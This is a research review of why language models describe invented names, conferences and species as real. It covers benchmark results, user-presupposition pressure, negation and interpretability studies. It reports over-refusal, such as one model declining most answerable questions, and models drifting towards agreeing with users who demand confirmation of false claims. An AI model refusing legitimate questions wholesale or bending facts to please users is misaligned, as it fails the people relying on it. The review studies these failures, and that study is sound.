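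The question about meaning also has the highest error rate, which is odd because it presupposes rather little. "Unicorn" has a meaning even though there are no unicorns. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places need a definite answer, whereas a question about meaning allows many plausible ones. Some of the invented terms can also be defined from the words in them. Anyone who knows the words in "urodynamic carotid stenosis" could put together a definition, and the judge would count it as a hallucination if it lacked enough caveats. The gap between 16.2% and 33.4% therefore probably reflects both the presupposition and how easy it is to produce something that sounds right.

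Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination on names mostly fell as size rose to 14 billion weights, then increased sharply at 32 billion. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions closely and found that 11 contained false or invented information about something related.

None of the prompts included a statement that the thing didn't exist, so the benchmark measures ordinary hallucination about invented things. The results cover only instruction-tuned models, not their base models, so they can't show which stage of training causes the hallucination. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

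### When the user presses the point

If presupposition matters, models should contradict a false claim less often when the request presupposes it more strongly. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into five requests that presupposed it with increasing strength. The table describes the five requests for one false claim, that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. It also gives the percentage of replies in which GPT-OSS 20B contradicted false claims at each level.

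| Strength | What the user writes about the Sphinx | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks whether it is east of the Nile | 72.7 | 78.8 |
| 1 | Has heard that it is, and asks for more | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| 2 | Calls this widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 47.9 | 63.4 |
| 3 | Mentions credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming it | 30.0 | 50.2 |
| 4 | Demands a report confirming it | 15.5 | 29.6 |

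Without reasoning, the model's accuracy is 57 percentage points lower on the demand, the strongest level, than on the neutral question. Reasoning at the medium setting recovers 14 of those points.

The last two levels change the task as well as the presupposition. A user who demands a report confirming something may want advocacy, and a model that writes it is following instructions, though not very responsibly. The first three levels are a fairer comparison because the user always asks for information. Across these levels, accuracy without reasoning falls from 72.7% to 47.9%. Medium reasoning raises accuracy at the third level to 63.4%, recovering more than half of the loss. So reasoning seems to help more against a presupposition in a question than against a demand to argue for it.

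The results for true claims suggest that demanding a report made the model more agreeable, not merely more confused. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B agreed with true claims 46.8% of the time when the question was neutral and 75.7% of the time when the user demanded a report, even though the same demand made its answers on false claims much worse.

GPT-OSS 20B is an extreme case, but two other models also declined substantially on false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 84.0% to 58.8%, and GPT-5 Mini at medium reasoning fell from 79.2% to 63.3%.

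A model can use its reasoning to build a case for a false premise instead of exposing it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 57%, the reasoning expressed some uncertainty, and in most of those the model then made small errors while collecting evidence and carried them through to a confident conclusion. About 12% of the failures involved evidence the model had entirely made up, nearly always at the two highest levels.

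When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS 20B from low to medium reasoning, its rate of hallucinating locations for invented things fell from 80.4% to 67.5% for names and from 72.7% to 43.9% for terms. These figures exclude some of the longer runs, which never reached a final answer, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. In PhantomBench, reasoning models hallucinated more than most of the others, but those models differ in much besides reasoning, so comparing one model with itself is more informative.

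The false claims in the graded test are mostly about real things, such as the Sphinx, and the user never denies those claims. When a prompt says a thing doesn't exist and then asks about it, the user states the truth and then asks a question that assumes the opposite. The graded results give some reason to think the question's wording could still lead the model to answer as if the thing existed, but they don't test this.

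### Invented animals and invented restaurants

*HalluLens* also tested 13 instruction-tuned models on invented things. For one part of the test, the researchers mixed words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to produce requests such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." For the other part, language models made up businesses, events and products, and the researchers used a web search to remove any names already in use.

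On HalluLens, the rate at which models treated the invented thing as real ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B. The same version of Mistral 7B had an overall rate of 33.9% on PhantomBench. The difference may be partly because a quarter of PhantomBench's basic question types ask outright whether the thing exists, while the requests in HalluLens are worded as if it does. Llama 3.1 8B did comparatively well on both tests, at 13.2% and 7.3%. A model's rank may therefore be more stable than its error rate, which depends heavily on the names and the wording.

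GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names but only 18.7% of the made-up businesses, events and products. This is probably because Latin species names follow a strict pattern and very many real ones are obscure, so an unfamiliar one is weak evidence that the name is made up. A person without a zoology degree would probably accept *Penapis lusitanica* as real too, but wouldn't describe its diet.

### What it costs to question every premise

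Making models more cautious about invented concepts may also make them abstain on real ones. On PhantomBench, the three models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real concepts (0.755) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). Models may have trouble distinguishing an invented conference from a small real one.

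HalluLens shows how expensive caution can be. Besides its requests about invented things, it has short factual questions that Wikipedia answers.

| Model | Treats invented things as real | Refuses answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks good on invented things largely because it refuses most things. But Qwen 2.5 14B accepted 29.6% of invented things, compared with 49.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, while refusing only about two percentage points more of the answerable questions. Some models seem to be better at telling real things from invented ones, and abstention training could in principle aim for this instead of a general reluctance to answer.

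A more selective approach checks the premises of each question before answering it. For "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", a model would identify the premise that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother, check it, and answer that it is false. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared several methods of this kind with asking the model the question directly. The methods that did better on questions with false premises generally did worse on ordinary questions.

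The weak point was checking whether presuppositions were true. On questions about cancer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions without documents to consult, but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Because it also rejected two thirds of the true presuppositions, its high score on the false ones is weak evidence that it could tell true from false. Letting it reason first lowered the number of true presuppositions it accepted from 38 to 25. It did better on simple facts about people and works, where, with web search, it accepted 229 of 300 true presuppositions and rejected 281 of 300 false ones.

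Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often users ask bad questions. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and judged that about 13% had a false presupposition. They graded answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

With these weights, a method that loses 0.1 points on ordinary questions has to gain about 0.67 on false-premise questions to keep the same overall score. Even a method that raised the false-premise score from 1 to 5 would lower the overall score if it lost more than 0.6 points on ordinary questions. By this measure, answering directly did best on all four test sets.

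The exact weights are debatable. A sample of 100 leaves the 13% quite uncertain, and the rate could be higher in medicine or law, where users know less. The formula also gives an unnecessary correction the same weight as a failure to correct that scores equally low. When a patient asks about a treatment, an unnecessary "are you sure?" is surely less harmful than failing to say that the treatment doesn't exist.

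A prompt that says a particular conference does not exist should avoid this trade-off, because the model can decline to give a date for that conference without becoming more likely to question whether others are real.

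## Why denying a thing does not remove it from the model's predictions

A sentence that denies a thing also mentions it. People who try not to think of a white bear often find the thought harder to avoid, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Language models could have a similar weakness. Repeating the name in the sentence "No conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exists" would then make the model more likely to describe the conference, which researchers call priming.

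The main alternative explanation to priming is weak suppression, in which the denial lowers the probability of a description, but the description was so likely to begin with that it often appears anyway. Both could produce the same bad reply, but deleting the denial should make descriptions rarer under priming and more common under weak suppression.

### Words in the prompt become more likely

Models tend to reuse words that appear in their prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) placed a sentence such as "On the inside, bananas are white" before a prompt whose correct completion was "orange", and the probability of "white" went up. This happened in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even when the added text was random tokens. The effect was stronger when the added sentence was false.

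Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found across 26 models that a whole sentence also becomes more probable once it has appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is true. The effect is weaker in larger models. It depends on 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Switching those heads off reduced the effect without hurting performance.

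Priming exists, but a nonexistence statement probably adds little to it, because the question "When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held?" already contains the name. A denial adds at most a second mention, and "No conference of this name exists" doesn't add even that. Priming should also make the model more likely to repeat the denial, since the denial is in the prompt too.

### Forbidding a word

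The most detailed comparison of priming and weak suppression is Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which tested instructions not to use a particular word. Rana gave 2,500 short prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model. Each prompt had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is". Rana accepted a prompt only if another language model, without seeing the intended word, gave it as its best answer. Qwen then answered each prompt in one word, both with and without a ban on the expected word.

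Rana first measured how strongly the model leaned towards the word when nothing forbade it. This baseline probability, P0, is the probability that the answer's first word is the target:

P0 = Σ P(v) × P(end | v)

The sum runs over spellings v, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The second factor is the probability that the word ends after v, so "Parisian" doesn't count. Rana then drew 16 answers to each prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all.

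| P0 | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend, with p as the probability that an answer breaks the ban:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If P0 is 0.1, the value in brackets is about −2.67 and p is about 6%. If P0 is 0.9, the value is about −0.47 and p is about 39%. Without the ban, the model would produce the word roughly 10% and 90% of the time respectively, so the ban helped in both cases. It prevented far more unwanted answers when the model strongly favoured the word, although more also got through. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts scatter widely around it.

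On average, then, the ban suppresses the word too weakly. But its effect varied among the 624 prompts that Rana classed as failures, meaning that the model broke the ban even when it always chose its most probable next token. In 40% of them, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the model still produced the word. In 27%, the ban raised the word's probability, as expected from priming. In the remaining third, the probability fell only slightly or not at all. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the successes, about half the rate in failures.

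Some of that difference may come from the definition of failure. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word appears, which selects for cases where the word's probability under the ban was high. Rana acknowledges this problem when comparing how much the ban suppressed the word in failures and successes, and the problem applies here too.

Priming was most visible when the model was unlikely to use the word to begin with. For prompts with P0 below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures and lowered it by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes, so the average change across all 1,004 prompts was close to zero. For prompts with P0 of 0.8 or more, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes but by only 0.19 in failures.

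Rana also looked for where failures and successes diverge inside Qwen2.5-7B, which processes text in 28 successive layers, numbered 0 to 27. The logit lens, a method that reads an intermediate layer as if it were the final one, showed almost no probability for the forbidden word up to layer 21. Failures and successes diverged in layers 22 to 27. For prompts with high P0, the word's final probability under the ban was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. Without the ban, the same two groups of prompts were almost identical, at 0.94 and 0.93.

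Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. In the last layer, attention lowered the model's raw score for the forbidden word and the feed-forward network raised it, in both successes and failures. In failures, the feed-forward network raised the score more (by 12.4, compared with 9.7 in successes) and attention lowered it less (by 0.8, compared with 1.2).

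To test whether these late layers cause the outcome, Rana copied the model's internal state from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had primed the word. However, the test sampled equal numbers of prompts from each band of P0, so it included a larger share of low-P0 failures, where priming is typical, than the full set did.

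The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this possible sign of priming does not distinguish the two. An earlier version of the paper had not checked the successes. The corrected analysis is careful, but it covers only one fairly small model giving one-word answers.

### Text between the ban and the answer

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested whether a ban on a word wears off as more text follows it. They gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They followed each ban with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, then measured the probability of the forbidden word. They report that the word became more likely immediately after the ban, and that this rebound was strongest when the added text was on the same topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an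 exception, with little or no rebound.

This sounds like strong support for priming, but the comparison behind it is weak. The measure of rebound is

Δ = log₂ P(word after this much text) − average log₂ P(word after the longest texts)

and every prompt in both terms contains the ban. A positive Δ shows that "sheep" is more likely soon after somebody has mentioned sheep than a thousand tokens later. The same would probably be true after "Do mention sheep." The researchers describe a control without the ban, but the rebound figures they report use Δ. Sentences about cows and pigs might also make "sheep" more likely with or without a ban. And several of the nine are base models, which treat "Do not mention sheep" as text to continue, not as an order.

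According to the abstract, rebound intensifies with longer distracting text, but in the detailed results it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts for every model except GPT-OSS-20B.

Mann and colleagues also switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the early layers tended to suppress the forbidden word, and the heads that promoted it most strongly were in layers 12 to 17 of 32. Those layers come earlier than the split Rana found in Qwen2.5-7B, but the models and measures differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

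### Negated questions

Newer models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models tested repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

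The rates may overstate how often models mishandle negation in ordinary use. The researchers kept only grammatical and unambiguous questions, but people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

The models' internal activity is more informative, and it supports weak suppression. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head helps retrieve the answer by attending to a key word in the question, such as "Spain" when the answer is "Madrid". Negation reduced the head's attention to such words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled it correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its original answer. Doubling the changes that negation had produced in a selected set of neurons eliminated 41% of the failures, so negation had been working in the right direction, but not strongly enough.

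Models were also more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident in, which matches the role of P0 in Rana's results. Further training can correct much of this. After training with a method that requires a larger shift for more confident answers, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 97% of the time, up from 58%, on the question type used in training, and 85%, up from 47%, on other types.

### From a forbidden word to a thing that does not exist

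A model told that something does not exist may still use its name, which a ban on the word would forbid. Even if the denial makes the name more likely to appear, it does no harm unless it also makes the model more likely to describe the thing as if it existed. None of these experiments measured that, so they support an explanation of the failure only by analogy.

The model also has to suppress something different. In Rana's test, it has to suppress a single word, which is almost certain for many prompts. With Methods in Intelligent Human, the problem is the combined probability of all the replies that name a city. Nothing in the weights links Methods in Intelligent Human with a particular city, so "Vienna" may have a probability of only a few percent, and making it less likely achieves little if "Prague" takes its place.

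Yoon and colleagues found that when negation did change a model's answer, the new answer belonged to the same category as the old one 87% to 98% of the time. For example, a model asked what is not the capital of Spain would typically name another city. If denying that something exists works the same way, telling a model that there is no conference might change which city it gives as the location, but not stop it from giving one. This is speculative, since a question about what is not the capital calls for another city, whereas a statement that there is no conference does not, and models may well process the two differently.

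The results of the medical test by Omar and colleagues fit weak suppression better than priming. Their general warning reduced errors but didn't name the invented detail, so it was unlikely to prime the model with that detail.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested a more basic possibility, that models don't understand the denial at all. The test used true and false statements about geography that contained a "not", and compared each model's answers with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In all six base models, the probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the answers of some models did not reflect this information. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 4.54 is perfect, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus scored 0.80 and −0.88. Apertus did worse than guessing because it tended to rank the false statements as more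 likely to be true.

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus 4.54. The final instruction-tuned versions of all six models scored at least 3.10. Current chat models are therefore unlikely to fail simply because they cannot understand "not". However, Laubrock asked the models directly whether a statement was true, while a user asking for a conference's date does not.

### Training on documents marked as false

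Denying a claim fails most when a model is trained on the text containing the denial, rather than shown it in a prompt. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that labeled their own central claim as false. The models' belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. The same documents did not mislead the models when placed in the prompt.

One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents included invented Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Passages before and after each document stated emphatically that none of it had happened.

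Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same effect in Qwen3-8B. Most of the subjects Penman tested do not exist, so this is the closest counterpart in training to a statement that something does not exist. The table gives the percentage of replies that treated the content as false after training on documents with and without such passages.

| Subject | No warning | Marked as false |
|---|---|---|
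| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented things | 7% | 12% |

The warnings made no consistent difference. Penman's grading was suitably strict, since a reply that included made-up opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as accepting that the dentist existed, even if it never stated this.

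*Believe It or Not* had already reported a similar result. Disclaimers on training documents reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. Sheeran's victory is also implausible, but the warnings about it didn't help. The experiments used different models and different warnings, so it is hard to say how much plausibility matters.

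According to Penman's account of *Negation Neglect*, training has a built-in bias towards representing the claims as true. With some weights, the model would fit the documents and still treat the claims as false, but those weights are unstable, and further training eventually moves the model away from them. Penman suggests length may also contribute, because a warning contains far fewer tokens than the document it applies to.

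A reasonable explanation is that the story is longer than the warning, and training rewards the model for predicting every token. Learning that Sheeran won the race helps the model predict the race report, the interviews and the arguments about the training facility, while learning that the story is false helps it predict little beyond the warning.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. *Believe It or Not* describes training a model on chats whose system prompt called a set of claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. After this training, the model no longer believed the claims once the system prompt was removed. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents did less to prevent belief. The proposed reason is that the model could attribute the false content to a role it was playing, so the training changed how it played that role but not how it ordinarily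 answered.

The position of the negation probably matters too. A warning is separate from the claim it denies, so the document still contains many plain sentences in which Sheeran wins, and the model can learn from those. If every sentence carried its own negation, as in "Sheeran did not win", training on the document should be much less likely to teach the false claim. "No conference of this name exists" also has its negation inside the claim, so it is more like a document of negated sentences than a false story with a warning attached.

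Penman's remedy changes the training procedure instead of the documents. While the model trains on the false documents, small additional networks, which Penman calls Goggles, alter the updates to its weights. The resulting models treated the content as fictional in about nine out of ten replies, although the documents no longer carried any warning. So a model can learn both what a text claims and that the claim is fictional, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce that result.

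### A denial in the prompt

A user's statement that something doesn't exist is part of the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. Mayne and colleagues found that flagged documents in the prompt did not mislead models. Their results therefore don't explain why a chat model describes something after a user has denied its existence, and if anything they make the failure more surprising.

If a developer trained a model on the fake papers about bixonimania, an invented eye condition, the model could have learned to treat the disease as real despite the disclaimer, though nobody has shown that this happened.

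Other experiments suggest that models keep statements in the prompt separate from what they know. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with one, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. A refinement of the logit lens also showed that words such as "false" and "wrong" were much more prominent in the middle layers when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. These experiments tested false assertions about real things. A denial about an invented conference is different because the weights contain nothing that could confirm or contradict it.

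Where a statement appears may also affect how much weight a model gives it. *Believe It or Not* reports that false information changed a model's answers most when it seemed to come from a web search, and least when it was in the system prompt. A denial in a search result might therefore have more effect than the same denial in a system prompt, but the experiments did not test denials of existence.

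An important limitation of the evidence from prompts is that a model that understands a long warning may not act on a short denial. One of the warnings Penman quotes has four sentences stating that nothing in the document is true. A user's denial may be a single short sentence before or after a question that presupposes the opposite.

Penman's training method includes a prompt close to this case. To produce examples of good answers, Penman gave an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B a passage about an invented thing, a statement that the content was fictional and a question. The prompt also told the model to flag the fiction, so the answers show only what the model can do when told to. One answer begins by calling Crysolene-7 a fictional polymer that does not exist, then gives its supposed inventor and strength, and ends by repeating that none of this is real. A failing reply could contain nearly all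 the same details, but it would state them as fact before denying that Crysolene-7 exists.

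## How a model recognises a name it does not know

Chat models decline to answer some questions about unfamiliar names even when the prompt doesn't say that the person or thing does not exist. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, apologised that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. When the prompt was only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the markers for user and assistant, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball".

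In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku arrives at the apology. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of Haiku and used it to find features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with one kind of text, such as text about Texas. They then worked out which features strengthened or weakened others on a particular prompt.

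### A default that familiar names switch off

On their account, Haiku handles a question about somebody's sport as follows:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group labeled "can't answer". The model therefore starts out leaning towards an apology.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen "can't answer". This also happens by default.
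3. If the model has learned a lot about the person, as with Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. Meanwhile, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport. For Jordan it answers "Basketball". For Batkin, "can't answer" outweighs the push.

The model is pushed towards naming a sport whether or not the name is familiar. If something wrongly suppresses the "can't answer" features, the model will probably name a sport even when the name is unfamiliar.

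Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features like these in Google's Gemma 2. They asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

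To find features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types and chose those that ranked highest, which ruled out any feature that responded only to basketball players. The best features were in the middle layers.

The researchers tested whether a feature affects replies by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's internal state, a method called steering. They also removed the direction for unknown names from the model's weights. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B alongside those of similar tests on Haiku.

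| Model and question | Change inside the model | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Batkin's sport | Strengthened "known answer" | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Haiku, Jordan's sport | Weakened "known answer" | Sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Haiku, Jordan's sport | Strengthened "unfamiliar name" | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| Gemma, 100 questions about unknown names | Strengthened the unknown-name feature | Refused almost every time |
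| Gemma, the same questions | Removed that feature's direction | Refused much less often |
| Gemma, the same questions | Strengthened the known-name feature | Refused slightly less often |

These tests show that the features can control whether a model declines, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features matter in ordinary use. The steering in Gemma was about twice as large as the model's own internal state, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes much stronger than the features' natural activity. Removing the direction is stronger evidence because it tests what happens without a signal the model normally has. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the unknown-name direction also reduced refusals, but strengthening the known-name feature did not.

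Steering can also overshoot. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Moderate steering towards "unknown" produced a reply that it couldn't find any information about him, but slightly stronger steering produced a reply calling him a professional soccer player.

The features seem to affect retrieval as well as refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. The model has no facts to retrieve about an invented conference, so the effect on refusal matters more in that case.

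### What comes from the base model

Ferrando and colleagues found features in base models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the same features affected whether the chat versions refused to answer. This ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, and chat training probably linked refusal to it. Gemma 2's developers reported that including examples of refusals in training improved the model's factual accuracy.

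Haiku's default fits this account, since it depends on features for conversations between a user and an assistant. However, the pickleball reply came from the finished model without its usual format, not from Haiku's base model, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't compare the two.

Other evidence points to pretraining. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict whether an answer was a hallucination. They chose the neurons using trivia questions, then tested them on questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". The predictions were 72% to 97% accurate in five of six models, but 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where randomly chosen neurons did better. The neurons also helped predict hallucinations in the base models. Amplifying them generally made the chat models accept more false premises.

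The evidence that these neurons cause hallucination is weaker. In a follow-up on Gemma 3 4B, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) also found neurons that predicted hallucinations, but silencing them lowered trivia accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. A drop is odd if the neurons cause mistakes, though the grading counted refusals as wrong and the model may have refused more. Of the 22 neurons selected across three tests, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that had not been selected. A small set of neurons can therefore help predict hallucinations without being the mechanism that produces them.

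### When an unfamiliar name looks familiar

A model could fail to recognise an invented name as unknown because the name resembles real ones closely enough to activate the known-name features. "Methods in Intelligent Human" is a plausible example, since it begins like many real titles and contains only common words.

A model can fail to recognise a name that closely resembles a famous one. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" all activated the unknown-name feature. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the feature's activity and the probability the model gave to each token, so the feature doesn't seem to be a simple measure of how predictable the words are.

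They also tried 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models were unlikely to have encountered in training.

| Share of songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| The unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The known-name feature was wrongly active for up to about a fifth of the songs. The bigger problem may be that sometimes neither feature activates, which happened for at least 41% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B. This is harmless if a model has a strong default to decline, as Haiku seems to, but a model without one may have little to stop it from answering. Song titles are a hard test because many are ordinary phrases, and older songs may share them.

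One misfire in Haiku involved a real person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Asked to name one of his papers, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, but less strongly than for the question about Jordan's sport. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened these features enough, Haiku refused to answer. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, none of these features was active and Haiku declined. Activating them made it invent an answer.

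The model had evidently treated a familiar name as a sign that it had the answer. An invented name would first have to be mistaken for a familiar one. Such a mistake could explain why GPT-4o accepted about two thirds of the mixed-up species and medicine names in HalluLens, but nobody has published a study of these features in GPT-4o.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and safety

Models decline to answer when they don't know something, but also when a question is ambiguous or a request is harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same internal direction is involved in all three cases. For ignorance, they replaced the names in questions about real things with fictional ones, producing pairs such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The two questions differ only in the name,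 so other differences in wording can't explain the result.

They calculated an abstention direction for each kind of question from 64 pairs:

r = (average internal state when the model should decline) − (average when it should answer)

The researchers scaled r to length 1, then added it to the model's internal state with a strength m, or subtracted it. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, adding the directions in the middle layers made the model decline to answer more often, and subtracting them made it decline less often. Random directions had no clear effect. The paper plots the abstention rates but does not tabulate them. In one example, Qwen answered before steering that the Eco Tough-Guys were not a recognised baseball team. After the researchers subtracted the ignorance direction, it gave June 15th, 2023 as the date of the team's last no-hitter.

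The three directions turned out to be mostly separate. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and its values between the most effective directions were low:

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Ignorance and safety | 0.190 |
| Ambiguity and ignorance | 0.163 |
| Ambiguity and safety | 0.092 |

The safety and ambiguity directions have a cosine of 0.19, while random directions in this model typically score within about 0.02 of zero. This overlap is small, but it changed behavior: subtracting the safety direction made Qwen invent an actress for a character who doesn't exist. At that cosine, a push of 16 along one direction is also a push of about 3 along the other, and the researchers saw noticeable effects from small pushes. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on fictional names but barely affected responses to harmful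 requests.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger overlap. Across six models, the directions for ignorance and safety had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most similar. On this account, a model first commits to refusing, then specifies the reason in its late layers.

The difference may come from the choice of prompts. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused, paired with similar prompts that every model answered, so both of their directions capture refusal itself. Itai and colleagues did not select prompts by the model's behavior, so their ignorance direction may partly capture the difference between real and fictional names. They also computed cosines between directions from different layers. Neither result supports a single mechanism for declining,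 though the directions are clearly related.

### "I don't know it" and "it doesn't exist"

Saying "There is no country called Pineworth" requires more evidence than saying "I don't know of a country called Pineworth", because it is a claim about the world and not just about what the model knows. Not recognising a country's name is good evidence that the country doesn't exist, because there are only about 200 countries and any large model has learned about all of them. For a small conference, it is weak evidence. The model should say only that it doesn't know of the conference, unless the user has said that it doesn't exist, in which case the model can reasonably say so too.

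Research on declining to answer mostly does not distinguish between these two replies. Itai and colleagues counted either as abstention, and Son and colleagues used ignorance prompts that mix fictional, nonexistent and otherwise unanswerable things. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active both when it lacks information and when it corrects a question's premise.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago" as neither true nor false for a model, because both names are invented and the model can't have learned anything about them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that researchers can't be sure invented names never appeared in training, so such statements test unfamiliarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* separates unfamiliar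 invented names from well-known fictional ones. Harry Potter is familiar but doesn't exist, so a feature that only detects familiar names can't show whether something is real.

Models represent the difference between real and made-up things in some form. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked Qwen3-14B whether things were real or fictional and measured the probability it gave to the answer "real". This was 1% for Harry Potter and 3% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*. The average probability was 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones, such as a drug called tavoxidine.

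A probe of the model's internal activity, trained on unrelated true and false statements, gave a less decisive result. It assigned real things an average 76% probability of existing, and made-up things 45%. A figure of 45% looks more like uncertainty than confidence that the thing doesn't exist, though the probe may be a poor measure of what the model represents.

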